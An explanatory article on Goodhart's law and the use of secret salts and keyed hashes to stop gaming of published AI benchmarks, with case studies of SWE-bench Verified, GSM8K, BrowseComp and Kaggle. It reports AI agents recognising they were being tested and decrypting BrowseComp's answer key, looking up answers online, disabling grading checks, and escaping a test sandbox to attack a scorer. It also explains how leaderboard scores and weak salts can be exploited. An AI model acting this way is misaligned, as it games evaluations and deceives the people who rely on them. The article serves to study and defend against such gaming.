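# Goodhart's law and the use of secret salts to prevent gaming of a published benchmark

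## Goodhart's law, published benchmarks and the secret salt

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The developer builds the system, and the evaluator runs the benchmark on it. The scores can matter a great deal. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. The review also says that regulators will use benchmarks under the EU's AI Act to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

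Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once people optimise for it. In benchmarking, the main worry is gaming, which means raising a score without a matching gain in the ability the benchmark should measure. One defence is to publish the whole procedure except a single random value, the secret salt. Depending on the design, the salt determines which items count, what they contain, which answer the key marks as correct or how the evaluator combines the results. Developers can then read how the test works but still lack the information they would need to game it.

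### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets seemed to be the worst affected. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation.

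The wording of Goodhart's law that most people know comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was adapting a line by Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability a year earlier. Her wording widened Goodhart's claim from a statistical relationship between two quantities to any exam mark or ranking.

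The American psychologist Donald Campbell had already reached a similar conclusion while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test and defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

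*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) distinguishes Goodhart's observation of an inference that fails when the rules change from Campbell's observation of people exploiting a metric. Gaming a benchmark is closer to Campbell's Texarkana example than to Goodhart's money supply example, though both are now called Goodhart's law.

### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G, can see only a proxy M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M. For a benchmark, the regulator is anyone who chooses between AI systems by their scores, G is the ability that person wants, and M is the benchmark score.

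In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise. Picking the highest M therefore selects for luck as well as ability, so the winner's true ability is predictably lower than its score. Suppose twenty systems each have a true accuracy of 60% and their errors are independent. The best of the twenty will score about 66% on average on a 200-item test and about 63% on a 1,000-item test. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

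The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A set of short exam questions might likewise separate weak systems from middling ones but be of little use for comparing systems that answer nearly all of them.

Causal failure results from the regulator's own intervention. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skill changes one of the things that made scores on two tests correlate, so they will correlate less afterwards. A developer that uses a benchmark to guide training runs the same risk, even when acting in good faith.

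The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. Sometimes that agent chooses its target after seeing the regulator's metric, M, and Manheim and Garrabrant name this case after Campbell. In other cases the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. They call these cobra effects, after the (possibly invented) story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. In their model, the reward adds M to the agent's goal. The agent then finds and changes a factor that affects M but had stayed constant while the regulator was studying the relationship. With a published benchmark, one such factor is exposure to the test items. Before publication no system has seen them, so exposure cannot explain differences in scores. Afterwards exposure varies from system to system, and developers have considerable control over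 it.

Secrecy mainly counters this adversarial mechanism, because it withholds what the agent needs to know before acting. It may also restrain well-meaning developers, who cannot tune a model to items they cannot see. But it does not reduce noise or correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs very accurately but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Nobody had cheated, and a secret test drawn from the same collection of images would have contained the same drains and produced the same misleadingly high score.

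*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, by a reader of an earlier version of the four-way division, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use, and that it depends on who is acting while the other variants depend on statistics. The complaint about breadth is fair for benchmarks, because the word covers both a developer who trains on leaked answers and one who drills a system in a question format, and a secret salt affects these two quite differently.

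### Three routes to an inflated score

The most direct route is memorising the items. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, so a published test can end up in the training data without anyone intending it. Researchers call this contamination, a term that also covers answers reaching a model during the test. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems posted on the competition site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems posted later. More recent systems can also search the web during a test. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, has recorded models going online to find walkthroughs for hacking exercises, which it classes as "solution contamination".

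A developer can use score feedback to tune a system to a benchmark even when the items stay hidden. The developer submits a version, reads the score, keeps the changes that raised it and submits again. Each gain is partly real improvement and partly luck with those particular items. A developer who submits twenty equally good variants and announces the best result is deliberately reproducing the regressional example above. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting from test-set reuse.

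A developer can also train a model narrowly for the kind of task a benchmark tests, which requires only a description of the test, not its items or any scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that developers have optimised language models for answering multiple-choice questions, a format common in benchmarks. Fresh items do little to prevent this. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, remarks that knowing the usual types of question gives some students an unfair advantage even when examiners write a new test every year. Whether such preparation counts as gaming depends on whether it improves the ability the evaluator hoped to encourage. For example, practice inflates a programming score if it improves a system only at one benchmark's style of question and not at programming in general. Campbell reported the same unsettled argument about tutoring pupils on similar items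 from other tests.

This kind of inflation has affected tests as different as SWE-bench Verified (software repair), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BrowseComp (web research). CAISI also describes "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for instance by disabling the checks in a coding task. Keeping the choice of items secret does not fix such gaps.

### Hash functions and salts

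A secret salt is usually used with a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always returns 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, but a tiny change in the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover the input from the output, but anyone can guess an input, hash it and check whether the result matches.

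Salts make it harder to guess passwords from a stolen file of hashes. A careful website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself, and compares hashes when somebody logs in. Without salts, a thief who stole the file could hash a list of common passwords once and look for matches across all the accounts. So the site adds a random string, the salt, to each password before hashing it, with a different salt for every user. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, and the thief must repeat the guessing for each account. The site can store the salts unencrypted beside the hashes, because only the passwords need to be secret.

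The salt must be kept secret because it is the only secret input to the hash. The item identifiers and the hash function are public, so anyone who also had the salt could repeat the calculation and get the evaluator's result. The salt therefore serves as a cryptographic key. A hash that takes a secret key along with its input is called a keyed hash, and HMAC is the standard way to build one from a function such as SHA-256.

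An evaluator who uses a keyed hash to assign items wants it to behave like a fresh random draw for each identifier. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), a paper on hiding a detectable signature in AI output, defines a suitable ideal in which a secret key assigns every code an independent score, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Knowing some scores therefore doesn't help predict the rest. Real keyed hashes only approximate this ideal, but no feasible computation can distinguish a good one from it.

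### Scoring a secret fifth of the items

Take a benchmark of 1,000 published items of which the evaluator wants to score a fifth. The scheme goes as follows.

1. The evaluator draws a long random salt and keeps it private.
2. Every item has a permanent public identifier, such as "item-0417".
3. The evaluator computes the keyed hash of each identifier under the salt and reads the output as a fraction between 0 and 1.
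4. Items with a fraction below 0.2 count towards the score.
5. The system answers all 1,000 items, and the evaluator publishes its accuracy on those that count.

The fixed cut-off selects 200 items, give or take a dozen or so. An evaluator who wants exactly 200 can rank the items by hash and take the lowest 200, as the example below assumes. The advantage of the cut-off is that adding items later does not change which of the old ones are selected. In either version the system has to answer the whole set, because a developer whose system received only 200 questions would know which ones mattered. The evaluator does not hand-pick items, but it could still try different salts until one gave a favourable selection. This is one reason to publish a commitment to the salt before any results come in. The commitment is a hash that later proves nobody swapped the salt.

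Now suppose a system answers 60% of the items correctly, and its developer can tune it to answer any 200 of them correctly. If the developer knows which 200 items count, it tunes the system to those, and the system scores 100%. If a secret salt picks them, the developer must choose blindly, and on average a fifth of the 200 tuned items, or 40, will count. The system gets those 40 right, along with 60% of the other 160, which is 96. Its expected score is therefore 136 out of 200, or 68%.

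In general, a system with honest accuracy a, whose developer can perfect a share t of the pool, has an expected score of a + t(1 − a) under a secret salt. The salt cuts the inflation here from 40 points to 8. How much it achieves depends heavily on t:

| Items the developer can tune to | Score if it knows which 200 count | Expected score with a secret salt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 64% |
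| 200 | 100% | 68% |
| 500 | 100% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

A secret salt gives no protection against a developer who can tune to every item in the benchmark, because that developer doesn't need to know which items count. The defence therefore works only if tuning to each item is expensive. That may be true where a developer has to pay experts to write worked solutions, but it is unlikely where the answers are public, since training on a thousand questions with known answers costs very little.

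The system's accuracy over the whole pool is also 68%, because it correctly answers all 200 tuned items and 60% of the other 800, or 680 out of 1,000. Scoring every item openly would give the same expected result with less noise, since a single secret draw of 200 items is typically off by about three points. Secret selection is useful when grading takes a lot of work, such as when experts must read each answer, or when the evaluator wants to use one part of the pool for score feedback and another for the final result.

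Manheim describes the general principle, without the cryptography, that gaming a metric is harder and less rewarding on average when people know its components but not their weights. Choosing a fifth of the items is an extreme case, in which every weight is either zero or one. Manheim says secrecy works only if participants understand the goal even though they do not know the metric, since otherwise they have nothing to work towards. A published pool meets that condition fairly well, because developers can see what sort of ability the evaluator wants to measure.

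### Why the salt must be long

A developer who cannot invert the hash can still guess the salt. Suppose the salt is a four-digit number, one of 10,000 possibilities, and half the items count toward the score. To test its guesses, the developer needs to know whether a few particular items count. It might find out for one item by deliberately answering it wrong when it knows the right answer, then checking whether the score drops.

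Each known assignment rules out about half of the wrong salts, because a wrong salt agrees with the true split only by chance. Of 10,000 candidate salts, about 5,000 remain after one assignment, 2,500 after two and 10 after ten. About 14 assignments reduce the candidates to roughly one, since 2 to the power of 14 is 16,384, and a few more will remove any remaining false match. The search takes at most 140,000 hash computations, which a laptop can do in about a second, and the developer can then compute the status of every other item. If one item in five counts, each assignment provides a little less information, and the developer needs about 18.

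A random salt of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all would take around ten billion billion years. The salt must be random as well as long, because an attacker would soon try a phrase such as the benchmark's name and year.

A long salt protects only against this search. With unlimited submissions and exact scores, a developer could still learn the assignments one at a time, and 1,000 spoiled answers would reveal the whole selection without any attack on the hash. Manheim observes that secrecy tends to erode as people receive rewards and infer what the evaluator is measuring, so a secret metric works best when the evaluator uses it once and then changes it. An evaluator who reports scores repeatedly has to limit how many they release or make them less precise, however good the salt is.

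### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea of publishing everything except a short secret is much older than computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist writing on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the whole system. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that everything but the key may be public. Too many people handle a design for it to stay secret for long, and replacing it is slow and expensive. A key is short, few people need it, and its owner can change it quickly. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find its mistakes.

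The evaluator of the benchmark above can therefore release the item pool, the hash function, the cut-off and the grading code, and keep only the 128-bit salt secret. If the salt leaks, the evaluator draws a new one and scores the stored answers again. Many benchmarks do not make this much public. Eriksson and colleagues cite an examination of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, which found that only four provided scripts for replicating the results.

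Knowing how a cipher works should not help an attacker read the message, but a published pool of test items is itself good training material. Keeping secret which items count does not stop a developer from training on all of them. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the secret to determine the content of the test. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that rewrite programs to run faster, uses two secret seeds. One determines the inputs for a scoring tool that agents can use to time their programs, and the other determines the inputs for the final timing, which decides the grade. An agent that tunes its program to the tool's inputs therefore has not seen the inputs used for its grade. Because the agents run on the evaluator's machines, the seeds could also leak through the software images supplied to them, so an automatic check confirms that no image contains either seed.

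## SWE-bench Verified, GSM8K and BrowseComp as published tests

OpenAI released all three tests with their answers, though it encrypted the BrowseComp files. The scores have since become less reliable measures of ability, to very different degrees and for different reasons. A secret salt would have helped with only some of these causes.

### Remembered fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified measures whether an AI system can repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a bug report or feature request that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the text of the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the change has not broken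 anything else. The system gets credit only if every test passes. The original human fix remains in the project's public history.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contained vague descriptions and tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had each of 1,699 of its problems reviewed by three software engineers, and in August 2024 released SWE-bench Verified, made up of 500 problems that passed. AI developers soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they announced new models.

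In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

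In 49 of those tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. The tests for one task from the pylint project fail any solution that does not define a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description left out. For example, the description of one task from the mathematics library sympy covers one bug, while its tests cover three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

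The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, 2.7 points above the 80.9% that models had already reached. OpenAI calls these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so this ceiling is approximate. Near such a ceiling, a model that has memorized the original fix can gain points by reproducing the details that the hidden tests check.

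OpenAI first noticed this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested directly whether models had memorized the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the fix, and 15 turns to elicit those details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identifier alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. This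 is good evidence that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so it doesn't show how much of any score comes from memory.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. Secretly scoring a fifth of the tasks would not have fixed the benchmark, because a developer who trains on the 12 projects' public code covers all 500 tasks at once. This is the case in the bottom row of the earlier table, where the salt has no effect. As a stopgap, OpenAI recommended the public part of a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. For the longer term, OpenAI favoured tasks that experts write privately, which cost much more to produce and grade.

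### A fresh twin for GSM8K

GSM8K, released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this performance came from memorization by commissioning GSM1k, a matching set of problems that no model could have seen.

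Human annotators wrote the new problems without help from any language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8K examples and wrote a problem that took a specified number of steps to solve, to match GSM8K's mix of difficulty. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed these and other checks. The team dropped another 170 to match the size of GSM8K's answers, because language models find large numbers harder, leaving 1,205.

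A model's lower score on GSM1k, a new test built to match GSM8K, suggests overfitting only if GSM1k is no harder than GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, which suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier.

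Some models were up to 8% less accurate on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on the public problems in almost every version and size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also scored substantially lower on the new problems, which Zhang and colleagues describe as evidence of Goodhart's law. The leading models of 2024, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both sets, so their GSM8K scores were still a fair guide to their ability at school arithmetic three years after the test was published.

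Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the leading models' equal scores on GSM8K and its twin. The developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or strong models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between the two scores, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so the second explanation seems more likely. If it is right, equal scores show that a model can solve new problems, but they don't rule out that it trained on GSM8K. An overfit model may still be able to reason. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the twin but still solved more than half of the new problems.

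Leaked items explain only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was 0.36. One of the most overfitted models, a mathematics model built on Mistral, assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected similar problems for training or had used GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model. Choosing versions this way is a form of score feedback and requires no leak.

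The team kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Testing commercial models still required sending the questions to the developers' servers. The team thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back a few finished problems in case they did.

### Leaks that survive rewording

Rewording the published questions is a quicker check than writing a twin by hand. If a model has memorised the published wording, it should do worse on the new wording. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applied this check to five open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. A language model wrote two new versions of each, keeping the facts and the answer the same.

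On GSM8K, the five models' accuracy on the published wording ranged from 2.5 points below their accuracy on the rewordings to 4.5 points above it. None of the models had a clear advantage on the published wording of either test. Phi-3-mini, from a family that had scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, scored 82.0% on the published wording and 80.3% on the rewordings.

To test how informative such a result is, Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the published wording of 100 GSM8K problems and left out another 100 for comparison. They repeated the training four times per model. Accuracy on the leaked problems rose, relative to the ones left out, by 25 points in the published wording and by 19 points in rewordings that the models had never seen.

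The audit misses most of this because it measures only the difference in accuracy between the published wording and rewordings. If a leak raises accuracy on the published wording by g points, and a share s of that gain carries over to rewordings, the audit detects only g(1 − s) points. With g at 25 and s at 0.76, that is 6 points. The 95% interval for s runs from 0.50 to 1.13, so the data are also compatible with an audit that detects nothing. One of the four models, StableLM-2-1.6B, gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the rewordings, so an audit would have found the published version slightly harder for it.

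Rewording multiple-choice questions can fail to reveal that they leaked. When Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM on ARC questions together with the text of the correct option, its accuracy rose by 49 points on the originals and by 51 on versions with a reworded question and the same options. Rewording the options as well still left a gain of about 20 points. The same training without leaked questions changed accuracy by two points or less, so the training procedure alone did not cause these gains.

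These were small models with a heavy, deliberate leak, and the share that carries over may be quite different in a large model trained on a question once among trillions of words. The result still makes a clean audit weaker proof that a model is clean. It also means that a secret salt that picks one of several phrasings of the same question leaves most of the leak in place, because the model can still use the answer it learned. The salt has to change something that the answer depends on, such as the numbers. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2025 comparison of 20 ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that preserved the meaning of the questions was reliably better than leaving them unchanged.

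Models can have inflated scores and still be ranked in the right order. Opoku and Banahene describe a 2026 reanalysis in which Xiao and Cheng examined 47 public models and 74 deliberately contaminated or comparison models. According to its title, contamination "inflates scores but rarely reorders" leaderboards. Inflation may therefore matter little to someone choosing between two models, but it could badly mislead a regulator who needs to know whether a model has crossed an absolute threshold.

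### One-time tests from new papers

In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present ArxivRoll, a system that automatically builds a new test every six months from recently posted research papers. The model being tested must put a passage's shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences or choose the passage that comes next. The team keeps each test private until the evaluation, uses it once and then publishes it so that others can check the results. They compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once.

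Scores on a randomly generated test could depend on the random seed. Liang and colleagues checked this by generating one test 32 times from the same papers with different seeds. The standard deviation of Llama3-8B's score was under one point, so the choice of seed mattered little, at least for that model.

The "rugged score" is meant to measure how far a public test overestimates a model. It is the gap between the model's accuracy on the public test and on a matched private test, divided by the average of the two accuracies. A model with 75% on the public test and 25% on the private one would have a rugged score of 50/50, or 100%. The Qwen and Phi families had the highest rugged scores, some above 100%.

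The Phi result fits what Zhang and colleagues found, but the rugged score is a poor measure of contamination. The public questions test knowledge and problem-solving while the private ones test sentence ordering, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other without any contamination. Some of the private scores are also suspiciously low. If items have four options, as the published sentence-ordering example does, guessing would give about 25%, but Phi-4-Reasoning scored about 2% in computer science and Qwen3-14B about 5%. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and required an exact match, which probably penalised models that reason at length before answering.

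### BrowseComp's published key

BrowseComp tests whether an AI agent can find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI encrypted the test's 1,266 questions and answers so that readable copies would not spread into training data and search results. But it published the key so that anyone could run the test.

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answer key during an evaluation. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, the model inferred that it was taking a test, identified which one, and did this without anyone telling it to.

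This was rare. The model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, lists 11 unintended solutions of all kinds, not just decryption, in the multi-agent version of the test. They made up less than 1% of the questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again, and the model still answered eight correctly. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, so the public test remained a good guide here to what the model could do.

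The weakness is much larger than the correction, because a system that can decrypt one answer can presumably decrypt them all. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the key is the one thing the evaluator must keep secret, and BrowseComp's evaluator published it along with everything else. The encryption does stop a web crawler, which copies text without interpreting it, but it is no real obstacle to an agent that can read documentation and run code. OpenAI's advice after the SWE-bench audit, to put passwords on posted test data, has the same limit wherever the password is public.

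Agents have also found answers during tests in simpler ways. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that searched a project's version history for information about its future state. It also reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% once Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets. NIST counts such cases as cheating whether or not the model broke an explicit rule, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended.

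### Training for the test task

Some score inflation comes from training narrowly for the kind of task in the test, without any leaked items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from contamination and say it is not malpractice. But it distorts comparisons between models when one has had far more of this training than another.

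Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, as their main example. Newer models seem to get higher accuracy on it than older ones from the same amount of training compute. When the researchers gave every model the same task-relevant training before the test, the newer models' advantage disappeared, so the apparent progress had come largely from preparation for this style of question.

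The boundary with contamination is blurred in practice. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies training texts that match a test item in meaning but share no distinctive strings of words with it, so ordinary filters miss them. It focuses especially on "shallow generalization", where such texts also help a model with other items from the same benchmark that have no near-duplicate in the training data. A model can therefore score higher on items its developer never saw without getting better at the wider skill.

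Secrecy and fresh items of the same type do little to counter drilling on problems similar to a benchmark's. GSM1k, for example, would largely fail to detect it, because annotators wrote its problems to match GSM8K's, so a model drilled on GSM8K-style problems has the same advantage on both.

### What a held-out set closes

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the defence it defeats. Its definition is wider than that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues because it includes heavy exposure to the pattern of a test.

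| Type | What reaches the system | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, including a paraphrase or translation | Holding the item out of public view |
| Derivative | The document from which the evaluator wrote the item | Checking sources, or writing items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the system to predict | Using outcomes still unknown when training ended |
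| Distributional | Many examples of the same pattern | Altering names, numbers and details, or generating new items |
| Acquired | The answer, which the system finds during the test | Isolating the system and reviewing its actions |

One argument is that a held-out set, meaning items that developers do not see, prevents only direct contamination, in which models train on the test items themselves. SWE-bench Verified supports this argument. Even if OpenAI had kept the benchmark's 500 tasks private, derivative contamination would have remained, because models would still have trained on the projects' code and release notes. GPT-5.2 could still have recalled when Django added `edit_only`.

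The claim is a little too strong for acquired contamination. Claude Opus 4.6 could decrypt the BrowseComp answers only because OpenAI had posted them, so withholding them would have blocked that route. Angulo and colleagues' broader point still holds, because an agent may find answers left in its working environment, and a private test loses its protection as soon as somebody posts a copy. This contamination depends on what a given model could reach in a given run, so the benchmark's creator cannot rule it out in advance, and whoever reports the score has to report what controls were in place.

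The categories are harder to apply than their definitions suggest. Two outside coders applied them to 41 documents, including research papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. On the 29 documents used to measure agreement, they agreed poorly about how well each one dealt with acquired contamination. More than half of the disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether this type could arise in the evaluation at all. Disclosure was poor regardless of these disagreements, as none of the 38 documents in the final analysis addressed all five types.

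Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded they were targeting the scorer. Angulo and colleagues treat the incident as proof that such a breach is possible, not as evidence of how often it happens. Evaluators have to keep a secret salt, and any scoring program that uses it, on a machine the tested system cannot reach.

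## Kaggle, the Netflix Prize and Chatbot Arena: secret scoring sets and score feedback

An evaluator who reports a score on hidden items reveals a little about the correct answers. Organisers of machine-learning competitions want entrants to be able to track their progress, so they cannot withhold all scores until the end. Many divide the test items at random into two groups and keep the division secret. Entrants answer every item, and the organiser publishes scores on one group during the competition and uses the other to decide who wins.

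### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Entrants received about 100 million past ratings, from one to five stars, and had to predict the rating Netflix had withheld for each of the 2,817,131 customer-and-film pairs in a "qualifying set". According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, 1,408,342 of the pairs formed the "quiz" set and 1,408,789 the "test" set.

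In its contest rules, Netflix (2006) said it would not disclose which pairs were in the quiz set and which were in the test set. It published each team's error on the quiz set and withheld the error on the test set, which it used for judging. The error was the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error was 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. Because the division was random, that gap of 0.0011 is due to chance, even with 1.4 million ratings in each set. The winner needed an error of 0.8572 or less on the test set.

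Teams could not tell the two sets apart, so about half of any effort spent looking up particular ratings would have gone to pairs that did not count. An organiser could divide items the same way with a keyed hash of each item's identifier.

### Kaggle and current practice

Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning competitions, adopted the same design. As Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Kaggle shuffles the public and private items together and releases them all without answers. Its public leaderboard shows scores on the public items only. When the competition closes, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which determine the winner.

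Some organisers also hide the size of each part. In a 2026 thread on DrivenData's competition forum, *Test set size and final submission selection*, an entrant called Adilours asked how many exams the test set contained and how the organiser had split them. The organiser declined to say, which makes the public leaderboard harder to interpret, because a one-point lead is much stronger evidence on 10,000 items than on 200. The organiser also said that the final ranking would use whichever of a team's submissions did best on the private items. Teams therefore don't have to choose, but the rule rewards those that submit many similar versions, because each version is another chance to be lucky.

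AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* describes a stricter arrangement for a contest in which the test items are small neural networks with random weights. The organiser scores every submission on 50 public and 50 private networks and compares the two results to detect overfitting. After each phase, a team can nominate up to two submissions for a final run on new networks, which the organiser generates from unused private seeds. Only this run counts towards prizes. The organiser sets the number of new networks after seeing the finalists, to distinguish close competitors. This scheme needs a program that can generate good test items on demand. The Netflix Prize, which used real customers' ratings, had no such program.

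### How scores leak the answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that an entrant can climb a public leaderboard without looking at the data. Suppose the public part of a test has 10,000 yes/no items, and the answer to half of them is yes. A version of the paper's attack works as follows.

1. The entrant fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item, submits them all and notes the scores.
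2. It reverses every answer on any sheet that scored below 50%. A sheet that scored 49.6% now scores 50.4%.
3. For each item, it takes the majority answer across the 400 sheets, and submits the result.

The final submission scores about 56% on the public items. None of the scores the entrant saw depended on the private items, so it still scores 50% on those.

The 56% comes from combining many small advantages. A random sheet's score on n items has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point here. After the reversals, the average sheet scores √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above 50%, so it has a 50.4% chance of being right about any given public item. On average, 201.6 of the 400 sheets are right about an item, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right when more than 200 sheets are. The average is 0.16 standard deviations above 200, so under a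 normal distribution the majority has a 56.3% chance of being right.

With k submitted sheets and n items, the average is √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations above the threshold. When this is small, the gain in accuracy is roughly (1/π)√(k/n), or 0.32√(k/n). The gain doubles with four times as many submissions and halves with four times as many items.

| Random sheets submitted | Public score of the majority vote | Private score |
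|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 6,400 | 73.8% | 50% |

Picking the luckiest of the 400 sheets would score about 51.5%. Combining all 400 does much better because it uses the information in every score, including the low ones.

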